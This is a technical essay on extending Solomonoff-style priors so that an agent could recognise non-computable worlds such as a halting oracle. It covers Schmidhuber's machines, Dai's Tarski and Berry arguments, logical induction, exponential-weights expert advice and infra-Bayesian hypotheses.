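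One of his examples is a universe with apparently random noise, in which the nth bit of noise is 1 if the nth program halts and 0 if it doesn't. An editing program can start by writing 0s and change the nth bit to 1 if the nth program halts. Each bit changes at most once, so the program describes the whole history of this universe, though no ordinary program could print it.

General machines can describe all the limit-computable sequences, which a program with a halting oracle can print. A prior over these machines therefore has the same drawback as M₁. Some editing programs never settle, and Schmidhuber proves that no general machine can always determine which ones do, even if it is allowed to revise its answer finitely many times.

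He also describes a more restricted machine, the *enumerable output machine*, whose output always settles. It can revise its output only to a string that comes later in alphabetical order, with 0 before 1. If it has printed 0111, it can change this to 1000, but not back. Such a machine can print Ω, because the running total of halting programs' weights never falls. It can also print the list of halting answers, because each revision changes a 0 to a 1.

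Enumerable output machines and general machines can describe some sequences far more briefly than ordinary machines can. An ordinary program needs about n bits to print the first n digits of Ω, while an enumerable output machine needs only about log n. Other strings need about n bits even on an enumerable output machine but only about log n on a general one, so Schmidhuber calls them "even more random" than Ω.

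The probability that an enumerable output machine, fed coin flips, produces output beginning with x defines a new prior. Schmidhuber shows that it dominates M and that a program can approach its values. Each value is the difference between two numbers that a program can approximate from below. The new prior's next-bit predictions are therefore limit-computable, just as M's are. His machines weren't among the classes that Hutter compared, and they show that there is some room between M and M₁:

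| Prior | Non-computable sequences with positive probability | What an ordinary program can do |
|---|---|---|
| M | None | Produce estimates of M(x) that only rise towards the right value |
| Schmidhuber's prior for enumerable output machines | Some, including Ω and the halting answers | Produce estimates that settle on the right value but may rise or fall |
| M₁ | All limit-computable non-computable sequences | Produce estimates that fail to settle on the right value for some strings |

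An agent with Schmidhuber's prior could come to believe that the aliens' box will always be right, depending on how the box reports its answers. Its predictions would be no further from computable than those of an agent using M. If 1 means "halts", the agent's hypotheses include the complete sequence of answers. If 1 means "never halts", every correction changes a 1 to a 0, which the prior's machines can't do, so the complete sequence has probability zero. If programs could approach the sequence from both directions, it would be computable. The designer could cover both cases by averaging the prior with a copy that swaps 0s and 1s. The average would still be limit-computable, so by Hutter's theorem it would leave out some limit-computable worlds.

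The advantage over M also exists only in the limit. As Schmidhuber notes, the time a program needs to settle on the first n digits of Ω grows faster than any computable function of n. A program that had to output each digit by a computable deadline would beat M by at most a fixed number of bits. Schmidhuber argues that the most plausible prior for our universe may instead be the *speed prior*, which gives less weight to histories that take longer to compute.

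### From oracles to set theory

A designer might combine M, M₁, M₂ and all the higher finite levels, with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The combination still leaves out a device that could decide every statement of arithmetic. Statements of arithmetic can contain any number of alternating "there is" and "for every" phrases, so no finite level covers them all.

Dai had once proposed skipping the whole hierarchy by describing objects in set theory, the language in which mathematicians can express nearly all of mathematics. A description in this language only has to pick out an object, without giving a way to compute it. If the language has n symbols, each description d adds $n^{-\text{length}(d)}$ to the weight of the object it describes:

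$$W(x)=\sum_{d\ \text{describes}\ x} n^{-\text{length}(d)}$$

(As with programs, no description may be the beginning of another, or the weights would add up to infinity.) Dai called this the *set theoretic universal measure*. It covers Ω, the busy beaver function and every oracle in the arithmetical hierarchy, since set theory can define them all.

A later proposal used second-order logic. In first-order logic, "for every" ranges over individual objects, such as numbers. In second-order logic, it can also range over sets of those objects, which makes it possible to define the whole numbers with no unintended interpretations. Dai attributes the phrase "second-order logical Solomonoff induction" to Yudkowsky and to Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute. The hope was that an agent with such a prior could imagine even hypercomputers and time machines.

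If the prior is widened this way, nobody can say what some of the weights are. In the discussion of *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, a commenter asked about the description "0 if the continuum hypothesis is true, otherwise 1". The continuum hypothesis is the claim that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. The standard axioms of set theory can neither prove nor refute it, so they can't settle whether the description adds weight to 0 or to 1.

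Dai answered that it adds weight to 0 if the hypothesis is true and to 1 if it's false, even if no one can ever find out which. He compared this to the question of whether certain hard problems have fast solutions, which may also be beyond proof. People still have to decide whether to look for such solutions. He hoped that a general theory of mathematical uncertainty would handle both cases. Without such a theory, an agent could not use the prior.

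### Tarski's theorem and the truth machine

Even the language of set theory can be extended to a more expressive one. Alfred Tarski proved that a language able to express arithmetic can't define truth for its own sentences. Suppose some formula True(s) held exactly when s was a true sentence of the language. One could then construct a sentence L that is true exactly when True(L) fails. But by assumption, L is true exactly when True(L) holds. This is a contradiction, so no such formula exists.

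Dai applies the theorem to priors as follows:

1. Suppose that a prior gives positive probability only to things that have a finite description in some language.
2. An alien offers a device that, for every sentence of that language, says correctly whether it is true.
3. If the language could describe the device's complete list of answers, it could also define truth: a sentence is true if the device answers "true".
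4. By Tarski's theorem, the language can't define truth. The complete list therefore has no description, and the prior gives it probability zero.

People would consider the alien's claim very unlikely, but not impossible. Dai concluded that his set-theoretic measure doesn't fully capture induction either. The same argument applies to the version in second-order logic.

One commenter replied that such a device is impossible. If it could answer questions about its own universe, someone could ask it whether it will answer "no" to this very question, and neither answer would be correct. Dai pointed out that his device answers only questions in a particular language. That language can't describe the device, so it can't express the commenter's question. Describing a universe that contains the device would require a richer language, but that isn't a contradiction.

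Yudkowsky suggested choosing some axioms for set theory and imagining a device that determines whether a sentence is true in every *set* that could serve as a small universe. Second-order logic can describe this device. Dai replied with the sentence "the axioms are false". He took the axioms to be true of the universe of all sets, which makes this sentence false. But he also thought that any universe satisfying the axioms would be too large to be a set. The axioms would then be false in every set, and the device would output "true". Dai wanted to be able to imagine a device that outputs "false".

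Yudkowsky doubted that there is a single universe of all sets, since any universe might be part of a larger one. The difficulty would then be deciding which universe the device is about. He also pointed out that the problem isn't specific to induction, because no language in a collection can define truth for the whole collection. Dai agreed, but was still dissatisfied. He wanted either a prior that gives some probability to a truth machine for any formal language, or a principled reason for giving such machines zero probability.

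No prior of the kind Dai considered can satisfy the first demand. Whatever language a designer chooses for the hypotheses, Tarski's theorem identifies a machine that the hypotheses leave out. A richer language can cover that machine, but it will leave out another. The theorem also doesn't provide a principled reason to give truth machines zero probability, because it limits what a language can define, not what can exist.

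### Berry's paradox

Dai's other argument doesn't depend on the language of the hypotheses. It resembles a paradox about "the smallest whole number not definable in under a dozen words", a phrase that seems to define that number in eleven words.

One simple prior gives each positive whole number $n$ the probability $2^{-n}$. The smallest number with a probability below $2^{-10^{100}}$ is then $10^{100}+1$. This number is very easy to describe, so a prior that favours short descriptions should give it far more weight. Solomonoff's prior does, because a short program can print it.

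Dai then applies the same idea to any prior P whatever:

1. Let x be the smallest whole number to which P gives a probability below 1/3↑↑↑3. (3↑↑↑3 is the value of a tower of exponents, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, with about 7.6 trillion 3s.) There must be such a number, because the probabilities of all the whole numbers add up to no more than one.
2. That sentence is a short description of x.
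3. A prior that gives high probability to everything with a short description should therefore give x a much higher probability than P does.
4. So P is not such a prior.

If P is Solomonoff's prior, no short program can print the number x, although a short sentence defines it. A commenter objected that Solomonoff's method doesn't count the sentence as a description, because nobody can compute x from it. Dai asked how anyone could be sure that uncomputable physics wouldn't allow a device that finds x and shows it to us.

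Others noted that the description of x includes the description of P, which might be very long. The problem remains, because replacing 3↑↑↑3 with a much larger number can make the probability of x as small as one likes while adding only a few symbols to its description. Only a prior without any finite definition would avoid the problem, and no designer could specify one.

### The argument without description length

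Demski wondered whether the paradox depends on the assumption that shorter descriptions should always get more weight. He asked Dai whether the paradox would still arise if a good prior only had to dominate its rivals.

Dai answered by constructing a rival P′ that a given P doesn't dominate. For each n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, let xₙ be the smallest whole number to which P gives a probability below 1/3↑↑↑n. The rival gives xₙ a probability of $1/3^n$, and it scales down P's probabilities for all other numbers so that the total is one. (If the same number qualifies for several values of n, the smallest n applies.)

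| n | P(xₙ) is below | P′(xₙ) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1 in 7.6 trillion | 1/9 |
| 3 | 1 in 3↑↑↑3 | 1/27 |

P dominates P′ only if it gives every number at least some fixed positive fraction of the probability that P′ gives it. That fraction would have to be below about 1 in 850 billion to hold at x₂, and far smaller to hold at x₃. As n increases, the fraction needed at xₙ falls toward zero, so no fixed fraction works for every number and P doesn't dominate P′.

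Dai also worked out how much more expressive a language must be to define P′ than to define P. Tarski's theorem leads to a hierarchy of languages, each able to define truth for the one below. If a language at one level can define P, P′ needs at most the next level up. The argument is therefore another version of the climb from M to M₁ to M₂. Like Putnam's argument, it constructs a rival that puts its weight where the prior assigns almost no probability.

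### Does it matter that no prior is universal?

Demski first suspected that "the smallest number to which P gives less than 1/3↑↑↑3" might be ill-defined. Dai replied that it is well-defined for any well-defined P, and that trouble arises only if one talks about all well-defined priors at once. Demski agreed that this leaves an easy way to defeat any specific candidate prior. He thought a satisfactory solution might have to accept the paradox and explain why it does no harm.

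Yudkowsky's reply about computable reasoners is one such explanation. P′ can improve on Solomonoff's prior only by assigning probabilities that no program can calculate, so people whose reasoning is computable can't use it to make better forecasts. A commenter on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* took a similar view of sequences built to defeat a predictor. Solomonoff's method treats them as random, and the commenter couldn't imagine a more useful response.

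Another commenter suggested waiting. If someone ever built a device that found Dai's number x, it would falsify the physical Church-Turing thesis, and people could then redefine "computable" to include whatever the device produces. This is a sensible policy for scientists, who can change which hypotheses they consider. An agent that only applies Bayes's rule to a fixed list of hypotheses can't, so its designers would have to give it a way to revise the list.

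These replies work if the prior is used only for forecasting, but they don't give the agent a reasonable opinion about whether a hypercomputer exists. Demski accepted that no prior that a program can approximate would predict much better than Solomonoff's, but he still wanted one with additional virtues, such as explicitly recognizing a halting oracle given good enough evidence. Dai held that every formalization of induction covered by his arguments would have a similar problem. His 2025 post *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* links back to *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*.

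### A mixture of a few levels

Since no prior covers everything, a designer might settle for the first few levels. For example, the agent could use

$$\xi(x) = 0.9\,M(x) + 0.09\,M_1(x) + 0.01\,M_2(x)$$

By dominance, the mixture's total log loss exceeds M's by at most −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bits. It exceeds M₁'s by at most 3.5 bits and M₂'s by at most 6.7. So an ideal agent using the mixture predicts almost as well as one using M if the world is computable, and it can learn to believe in the aliens' first two boxes.

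M₂ already covers everything the mixture does. It dominates M₁ and M because a program with an oracle can ignore the oracle. But the mixture lets the designer choose how much weight goes to worlds with hypercomputers, which under M₂ alone depends on the details of the universal machine. By contrast, mixing priors over different universal machines at the *same* level just produces another Solomonoff prior, according to *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026).

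Physics offers no obvious way to decide whether hypercomputers should get a prior weight of 10% or one part in a billion. The choice has little effect on long-run forecasts, since even a weight of one part in a billion adds only about 30 bits to the agent's cumulative log loss. But it could determine whether the agent pays for a black hole computer that it has never tested.

The greater difficulty is that no program can approximate the mixture, because it dominates all limit-computable measures. A designer who wants to stay within the reach of limit computation would do better to include Schmidhuber's prior for enumerable output machines in the mixture than M₁ and M₂. Even then, any program the designer ran would be a computable predictor, so M's total loss could exceed the program's by at most a fixed amount. Adding levels can therefore improve a real agent's forecasts only if the agent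 has a hypercomputer.

Widening the prior could still improve the agent's decisions. An agent that gives some weight to halting oracles has a reason to build one, or to test one that someone else has built. To act on such a hypothesis, a computable agent has to draw conclusions about an oracle program without being able to run it. In the 2009 discussion, Demski suggested that an agent might partly approximate Schmidhuber's prior over general machines by using a theorem prover to find as many programs as possible that provably settle, and counting only those. He asked whether this would differ in any important way from approximating Solomonoff's prior. For forecasts, the difference would be at most a fixed number of bits, but the agent can use a proof to learn something about a sequence whose digits it will never be able to compute.

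## Can a computable agent reason about non-computable worlds in logic?

No program can calculate BB(n) for every n, but a program can prove many things about it. Running any n-state machine until it stops proves that BB(n) is at least that machine's running time. Finding an exact value is harder because it requires proving that every n-state machine still running will never stop. A commenter on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* notes that such proofs are easy for the great majority of small machines. But for some six-state machines, the proof depends on problems resembling the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved question about whole numbers.

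If a program can list a set of true axioms, those axioms can prove only finitely many values of BB. Otherwise, a program could take any n and find a number at least as large as BB(n), which no program can do, by searching the proofs for the value of BB(m) for some m above n. An agent that relies on proofs will therefore never know most values of BB, but it may know enough to choose between two actions.

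### Acting on a proof

Dai's bet on BB(101) was an example of choosing by proof when nobody can calculate the expected payoff. He proposed that a computable agent could make decisions this way in general. Its designers would give it an exact definition of a non-computable probability function, and it would act on what it could prove from that definition.

Suppose the agent's prior is an equal mixture of M and M₁, the prior over programs that can consult a halting oracle. Someone offers it the aliens' box for 1 unit. The box will bring in 5,000 units if it works and nothing if it doesn't. The agent finds a 10-bit oracle program that describes a world where the box works. (A real one would be far longer.) This program contributes ½ × $2^{-10}$, or 1/2,048, to the probability that the box works. The agent can't calculate the exact probability, because other programs may also describe such worlds,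 but they can only increase it. So the expected gain from buying is at least 5,000/2,048 − 1, or about 1.4 units, and the agent has proved that it should buy.

If the box would bring in only 1,000 units, the same calculation shows only that the expected loss from buying is at most about half a unit. Buying could still be the better choice, because other programs that describe a working box might more than double the probability. To prove that it should decline, the agent would need an upper limit on the combined weight of all such programs, and it might never find one.

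Dai compared his proposal to Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine*, a design for a program that can rewrite any part of its own code. The machine starts with an initial strategy and searches for a proof that a change would be an improvement, keeping its current strategy until it finds one. In the second version of the offer, a machine whose initial strategy was to decline would keep declining.

Dai thought a machine should also look for changes that are only *likely* to be improvements, since people can act on mathematical claims they haven't proved. He also wanted to change how the Gödel machine handles its prior, which is a fixed set of axioms about its environment. Schmidhuber held that designers can formalize any such assumption. Dai replied that nobody knows how to formalize the assumption that the world probably has a short mathematical description, because of problems raised by Tarski's theorem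 and Berry's paradox.

### Probabilities for sentences

To judge whether a change is likely to be an improvement, an agent needs probabilities for mathematical claims, but ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for uncertainty about them. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2. Probability theory requires a consequence to be at least as probable as whatever it follows from, so a perfect Bayesian would then have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

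A designer can still begin with an ideal reasoner who knows all the consequences of its beliefs, and give it a prior over sentences instead of programs. Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, construct one in a language rich enough for ordinary mathematics:

1. List all the sentences that are true in at least one possible world of a suitable kind.
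2. For each sentence on the list, choose one world in which it is true. Give the first world a weight of 1/2, the second 1/6, the third 1/12, and the ith 1/(i(i + 1)). These weights add up to 1.
3. The probability of any sentence is the total weight of the chosen worlds in which it is true.

If the language has a symbol for the box's answers, the list includes the sentence "The box answers 'halts' for exactly those programs that halt." The hypothesis that the box is always right therefore has a positive probability, which it could not have under M.

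The "suitable kind" of world is, roughly, one without exceptions that the language can't name. Hutter and colleagues give the example of numbered ravens. Logic allows worlds in which ravens 0, 1, 2 and so on are all black, but another raven, whose "number" comes after all the ordinary ones, isn't. An agent that believed only in such a world could see any number of black ravens without coming to believe that all ravens are black. If the agent gives these worlds zero probability, the probability that all ravens are black is the limit of the probabilities that the first n are. This is called the *Gaifman condition*, after the logician Haim Gaifman. Hutter and colleagues prove that, under this condition, any general claim with a positive prior probability approaches probability 1 as its instances are confirmed one by one.

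They contrast this with a prior that treats each raven's colour as a separate coin flip. An agent with that prior would give the next raven a 50% chance of being black, however many black ravens it had seen, and would remain certain that a non-black raven existed somewhere. Solomonoff's agent predicts the next observation much better, but it is just as certain that the aliens' box will eventually fail.

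However, an agent that could calculate the probabilities Hutter and colleagues define wouldn't need the box. Suppose the agent takes the axioms of arithmetic as given, and the names 0, 1, 2 and so on cover all the numbers. If a program never halts, the agent is certain that it hasn't halted by step 1, by step 2, and so on. By the Gaifman condition, the agent is then also certain that the program never halts. The same reasoning extends to sentences with more "for every" and "there is" phrases, so the agent is certain of every truth of arithmetic. No program can approximate such a prior, even in the limit. Hutter and colleagues acknowledge that their construction is incomputable and describe finding practical approximations as an open problem.

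### A prior that a program can approximate

Demski proposed a more modest prior in 2012. As *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes it, one draws sentences at random from a distribution that gives every sentence a nonzero chance, and rejects any that contradict those already accepted. The probability of a sentence is the chance that it ever appears in the resulting infinite list of accepted sentences.

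Any sentence consistent with the axioms can be drawn first, so its probability is at least its chance of being drawn first. If the hypothesis that the box is an oracle has a $2^{-60}$ chance of being drawn first, its prior probability is at least $2^{-60}$.

*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes Demski's prior as computably approximable. No program can always tell whether a new sentence contradicts the earlier ones, but a program can accept the sentence provisionally and keep searching for a contradiction. If it finds one, it removes the sentence and redoes the later draws. For any set of random draws, the beginning of the list of accepted sentences eventually stops changing. The paper also presents a variant that draws Turing machines instead of sentences.

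However, a prior that a program can approximate can't learn general claims as well as Hutter and colleagues' prior can. *New report* (2014), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announces a theorem by Will Sawin and Demski about coherent priors that converge to probability 1 on every true Π₁ sentence, such as "Program P never halts". According to MIRI's summary, if a program can approximate such a prior, the prior must give arbitrarily low probabilities to some true Π₂ sentences, such as "P halts on every input".

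If every true Π₂ sentence had a probability above 1%, a program could eventually tell true ones from false ones by approximating their probabilities. Each false one would have probability zero, since the prior would be certain of a counterexample, such as an input on which P never halts. The program would guess "true" whenever its estimate was above 0.5% and "false" otherwise, and its guesses would always settle on the right answer. This is impossible because Π₂ questions aren't limit-computable in general, so some true Π₂ sentences must have probabilities of 1% or less. The same argument works for any other threshold.

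"The box is a halting oracle" also has the Π₂ form, because it implies that for every program the box labels as halting, there is a step at which the program stops. The theorem means that no computable agent can both come to believe every true "never halts" sentence and keep a reasonable minimum of belief in every true Π₂ sentence, though it doesn't show that the oracle sentence in particular would get a low probability. Demski's prior doesn't meet the first condition. If the axioms can't prove that a program runs forever, "This program halts" might be drawn first, so the prior never assigns certainty to the program running forever.

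### How a seller could manipulate the agent

An agent that is still working out the consequences of its beliefs has to update when it proves something. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* shows that the obvious way of doing this, conditioning on the proven statement, is unsafe. Suppose the agent considers A and B independent and gives each a probability of 1/2. It then proves that A implies B, which rules out the case where A is true and B is false. The probability of A falls to 1/3, and the probability of B rises to 2/3.

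The alien selling the box could exploit this by looking for false mathematical claims that the agent hasn't yet refuted and considers 50% likely. For any such claim C, the statement "If C is true, the box is an oracle" is true whatever the box does, because C is false. Each time the agent learned such an implication without learning that C was false, its odds that the box was an oracle would double. Ten such implications would multiply the odds by 1,024, although the agent would have learned nothing about the box.

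*An Untrollable Mathematician* reports Sam Eisenstat's remedy, a version of Demski's prior with a Bayesian update rule. It requires only that the listed sentences be consistent under the simple logic of "and", "or" and "not". Nobody can push its probabilities up and down forever by choosing which proofs to update it on, and the probabilities become coherent in the limit.

### A market in mathematical claims

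Garrabrant and colleagues instead imagine a stock market in which a share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. Every day the agent sets a price for each sentence, which is the probability it currently assigns to that sentence. Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems one after another. The agent is a *logical inductor* if no reasonably fast trading program can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount.

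Garrabrant and colleagues give a program that sets such prices. Each price settles over time. If one did not, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) notes, a trader could make unlimited money, for example by repeatedly buying low and selling high. In the limit, the prices form a coherent set of probabilities.

Another trader keeps the price of the oracle hypothesis from falling to zero. She spends 50 cents on a share if the price falls below 50 cents, 25 cents on another if it falls below 25 cents, and so on, so she never spends more than $1 in total. If the price went to zero, she would buy more and more shares, each of which might still pay $1, because no proof would ever rule out the hypothesis. Her possible profits would be unlimited, which the definition forbids. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the limiting price of any sentence the axioms can't refute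 is at least a constant times $2^{-k}$, where k is the length of the shortest program that prints the sentence.

This guarantee holds only in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that an agent whose prices were all set to zero on the 23rd day would still count as a logical inductor, since it would recover later. They also acknowledge that their algorithm is impractical and isn't designed to make decisions.

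A positive limiting price for the hypothesis also doesn't guarantee that the agent gives positive probability to the actual infinite sequence of correct answers. Some programs run forever, but the agent's axioms can't prove that they do. In some of the agent's possible worlds, such a program halts after a "number" of steps larger than every ordinary number, much like the worlds with the extra raven. A box that output "halts" for that program would satisfy the hypothesis in those worlds. The agent can therefore believe that the box is an oracle while being unsure which answers a true oracle would give.

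### Strictly dominating the Solomonoff prior

A logical inductor can also predict ordinary data. Garrabrant and colleagues add symbols $b_1, b_2, \ldots$ for the observed bits, and the axioms contain no information about these symbols. The probability of a string is the limit of the probabilities the inductor assigns to the sentence that describes it. They prove that these limiting probabilities strictly dominate M.

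The second part depends on *completions* of arithmetic. A completion is an infinite list that marks every sentence of arithmetic as true or false without contradicting itself or the axioms. No program can print one, and even a program that uses coin flips has probability zero of producing one. M therefore gives the set of all completions probability zero.

A logical inductor, by contrast, gives the set a positive probability. A program can list the requirements for a completion. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if a program can list infinitely many sentences that are consistent with each other and the axioms, the limiting prices give a positive probability to all of them being true. This doesn't follow from each sentence having a positive probability. If the sentences were like independent coin flips, the probability that all of them were true would be zero.

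If aliens offered a device said to mark every sentence of arithmetic true or false consistently, the agent could come to believe that the device would always do so. By Tarski's theorem, though, the agent's language couldn't describe a device that judged every sentence of that language correctly. The limiting prices are limit-computable, so by Hutter's theorem they also do not dominate all limit-computable measures.

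### Stating and testing the oracle hypothesis

To consider the aliens' box, the agent could number all programs and let B(n) stand for "The box answers 'halts' for program n". The oracle hypothesis is then

$$\forall n\,\big[\,B(n) \leftrightarrow \exists k\ (\text{program } n \text{ stops within } k \text{ steps})\,\big]$$

In words, for every n, the box answers "halts" if and only if program n stops within k steps for some number k. Suppose this sentence takes 60 bits. One rival hypothesis is that the box is the counterfeit, which runs each program for only $10^{100}$ steps. To describe it, the agent has to add "and k is at most $10^{100}$", which might take another 10 bits. Another rival is that the box guesses at random.

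The scientists first ask 100 questions whose answers the agent can prove. They then ask about the program that counts to $10^{101}$ and stops, and the box correctly answers "halts". If we consider only these three hypotheses and start each with a weight of 2 to the minus its extra length, the weights change as follows:

| Stage | Guessing | Counterfeit | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 1 | $2^{-70}$ | $2^{-60}$ |
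| After 100 correct answers | $2^{-100}$ | $2^{-70}$ | $2^{-60}$ |
| After the counting question | $2^{-101}$ | 0 | $2^{-60}$ |

After the first 100 answers, the agent is about 99.9% confident that the box is an oracle. The counting question then eliminates the counterfeit.

Unlike Solomonoff's prior, a prior over sentences can favour the oracle, because the oracle's description needs no time limit and is therefore shorter. There are infinitely many counterfeits, one for each possible limit, but if no limit's description is the beginning of another, together they start with no more weight than the oracle. As the scientists rule out larger and larger limits, the total weight of the remaining counterfeits shrinks towards zero.

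The more closely a false oracle imitates a real one, the harder it is to rule out. An agent with the ideal prior of Hutter and colleagues would become certain that a true oracle is genuine, because the agent already knows all the correct answers. By Kosoy's theorem about tests, no computable agent can be guaranteed both to become certain of a true oracle and to reject every box that isn't one.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains a logical inductor when it adds any finite record of the box's answers to its axioms. For an endless record, their theorem requires an efficient program to generate the observations, and no such program can produce a true oracle's answers. They mention that one could build a logical inductor with access to random bits by adding one bit each day, but they don't pursue this.

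### What the agent gains by recognizing an oracle

Anyone who uses one of these priors still has to run a program, so by the log-loss bound they can beat M at forecasting by at most a fixed number of bits. Demski made the stronger claim in 2009 that a prior based on description length is a Solomonoff prior if the underlying system of deduction can express every computation.

This claim turned out to be too strong, since the limiting prices of a logical inductor strictly dominate M. But an agent has to act on its current prices rather than their limit.

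The explicit recognition that Demski wanted would let the agent learn mathematics from the box. Suppose the agent is 99.9% sure that the box is an oracle, and expects random guesses if it is not. It thinks a particular program has only a 20% chance of running forever, but the box answers "never halts". The agent's confidence in the box falls slightly, to about 99.75%, while its probability that the program runs forever rises to 99.8%. It now has a well-founded opinion about something that no one may ever observe. Solomonoff's agent could predict the box's answer without connecting it to whether the program runs forever.

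The other advantage is that the agent can reason about devices nobody has built yet. If it can state a physical theory in logic, it can deduce from the theory that a black hole computer would answer halting questions. It then has a reason to consider paying for one before seeing any of its answers.

What the agent can deduce still depends on its axioms. Dai asked whether one could define a language containing every truth that a computable mind could prove, since there would be no point in extending it further. Demski replied that it would contain every truth that anyone can state in finitely many words, because for each truth there is a computable system that takes it as an axiom. He concluded that adding true axioms to a computable logic is always useful, but the difficulty is knowing which axioms are true. A trusted box could help, because the agent could ask it whether a program that searches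 for a contradiction in some new axioms will ever halt. If the answer were "never halts", the agent would learn that the axioms were consistent, though not that they were true.

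## Can an agent do without the true world among its hypotheses?

A prior widened with oracles or logic always leaves some worlds out. Designers can also look for methods that still work when the true world isn't among the agent's hypotheses.

The log-loss bound is one such guarantee, but it didn't stop the agent from guessing wrong in every round against the hypercomputer. Prediction with expert advice offers a similar guarantee for wrong guesses and other losses. *How to Use Expert Advice*, by Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, compares the number of mistakes a method makes on any sequence of bits with the number made by the best of a group of "experts". An expert can be any rule that makes predictions.

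### The exponential-weights rule

The agent gives each expert i a starting weight $w_i$, and the weights add up to no more than one. In each round, every expert has a loss between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one. The agent multiplies each expert's weight by $e^{-\eta \times \text{loss}}$, where η is a small number that controls how fast it learns. If η is 0.1, a wrong guess costs an expert about 10% of its weight. The agent then picks an expert at random for the next round and copies its guess. Once expert i has a total loss of $L_i$, the agent picks it with probability

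$$p_i=\frac{w_i\,e^{-\eta L_i}}{\sum_j w_j\,e^{-\eta L_j}}$$

After T rounds, the agent's expected total loss satisfies

$$L_{\text{agent}}-L_i\;\le\;\frac{\ln(1/w_i)}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}$$

for every expert i. *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates this theorem, from a textbook by Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi, for N experts with equal weights, which makes the first term (ln N)/η. The proof also works for unequal weights:

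1. Add up the weights of all the experts. The total starts at no more than 1.
2. In a round where the agent's expected loss is ℓ, the total shrinks to at most $e^{-\eta\ell+\eta^2/8}$ of what it was. This follows from a lemma by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding about random numbers between 0 and 1.
3. After T rounds, the total is therefore at most $e^{-\eta L_{\text{agent}}+\eta^2T/8}$.
4. The total is also at least $w_i\,e^{-\eta L_i}$, because expert i's weight is part of it. Comparing the two limits and taking logarithms gives the bound.

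The last step repeats the dominance argument. For log loss, η can be 1 and the term ηT/8 disappears, which leaves the earlier bound. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) uses a bound of this shorter form.

Suppose an expert takes 100 bits to specify and has a starting weight of $2^{-100}$, so that ln(1/w) is about 69. Over a million rounds, the best choice of η is about 0.024, and the agent's expected loss exceeds the expert's by at most about 5,900. That is less than 0.6% of the rounds. (An agent that doesn't know how many rounds there will be can plan for a small number and start again with twice as many each time it runs out, at a modest cost.)

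In the guessing game, the rival who always guessed 0 led the deterministic agent by about half a million after a million rounds. Against an agent that uses exponential weights, the rival's expected lead would be at most about 5,900. This bound holds even if the opponent has a halting oracle and knows all the weights, as long as it can't foresee the agent's random choices.

The agent can also benefit from the aliens' box without any hypothesis about what the box is. One of its experts can repeat the box's answers. If the answers are right in every check, the agent makes at most about 5,900 mistakes in a million checks. But this guarantee is only relative to the experts, so if every expert is wrong about half the time, as with the digits of Ω, the agent will be too.

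Putnam's argument still limits the list of experts, because no program can carry out the method with every computable predictor on it. A real agent therefore has to use a shorter list, such as programs with a time limit. The bound then covers only the experts on that list, but it holds in every world.

### When actions change the future

The bound compares the agent with experts on the losses that actually occurred. This comparison can be misleading if the agent's actions affect its later losses.

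Suppose an agent looks after a machine. Each day it can maintain the machine, for a loss of 0.1, or skip maintenance. If it skipped the day before, the machine breaks down and the agent loses 0.8. An agent that always skips therefore loses 0.8 a day, while one that always maintains loses 0.1. But in the record of an agent that always skips, the machine breaks down every day, so an expert who recommended maintenance would seem to have lost 0.9 a day, 0.8 from the breakdown and 0.1 from maintenance. Exponential weights would therefore lead the agent to skip. After a million days it would have lost about 800,000 instead of 100,000, without violating the bound.

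The difference between the agent's loss and that of the best expert is called *regret*. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012) explains that, when the opponent reacts to the agent, ordinary regret describes a peculiar situation in which the opponent responds to the moves the agent actually made while the agent secretly makes different ones. The paper proposes *policy regret* instead, which compares the agent's loss with what it would have been if the agent had made the other moves and the opponent had reacted to them.

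Policy regret is the right measure for the machine, but it's much harder to keep low. The paper proves that if a player sees only the losses of its own actions, no method can guarantee that its policy regret per round shrinks to zero. This is because the player's first move might determine all its later losses, and it could find that out only after making the move.

The paper gives a better result for opponents who remember only a limited number of past moves. The player divides the rounds into blocks and repeats one action within each block. In the machine example, the total loss over a ten-day block is at most 1.8 with maintenance and at least 7.2 without it, so the agent learns to maintain the machine. In general, the method turns an algorithm whose regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$ into one whose policy regret grows like $T^{2/3}$, or about 10,000 after a million rounds, ignoring constants.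 *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) also assumes limited memory, for games where the players can't see everything.

Expert advice therefore requires an assumption about the world when it is used for acting, though not when it is used for forecasting. A black hole computer would take many years of work before it gave its first answer, so short blocks would show the work but not the answer.

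### Descriptions that leave part of the world open

An expert who predicts only some events makes a claim about only part of the world. *Infra-Bayesianism*, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, uses hypotheses of this kind. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the agent judges an action by its worst expected result over the whole set:

$$\mathbb{E}_\Psi[f]=\min_{\mu\in\Psi}\mathbb{E}_\mu[f]$$

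Here Ψ is the set of distributions and f is the reward.

In the two-orb example, the second orb repeats each digit that the first one emits. The hypothesis "the second orb copies the first" corresponds to the set of all distributions in which this happens. The first orb's digits can be coin flips, the digits of Ω, or digits picked by an enemy. A hypothesis is true if the real distribution belongs to its set, so this one can be true in a non-computable world. A program can still express it because the hypothesis doesn't specify the first orb's digits.

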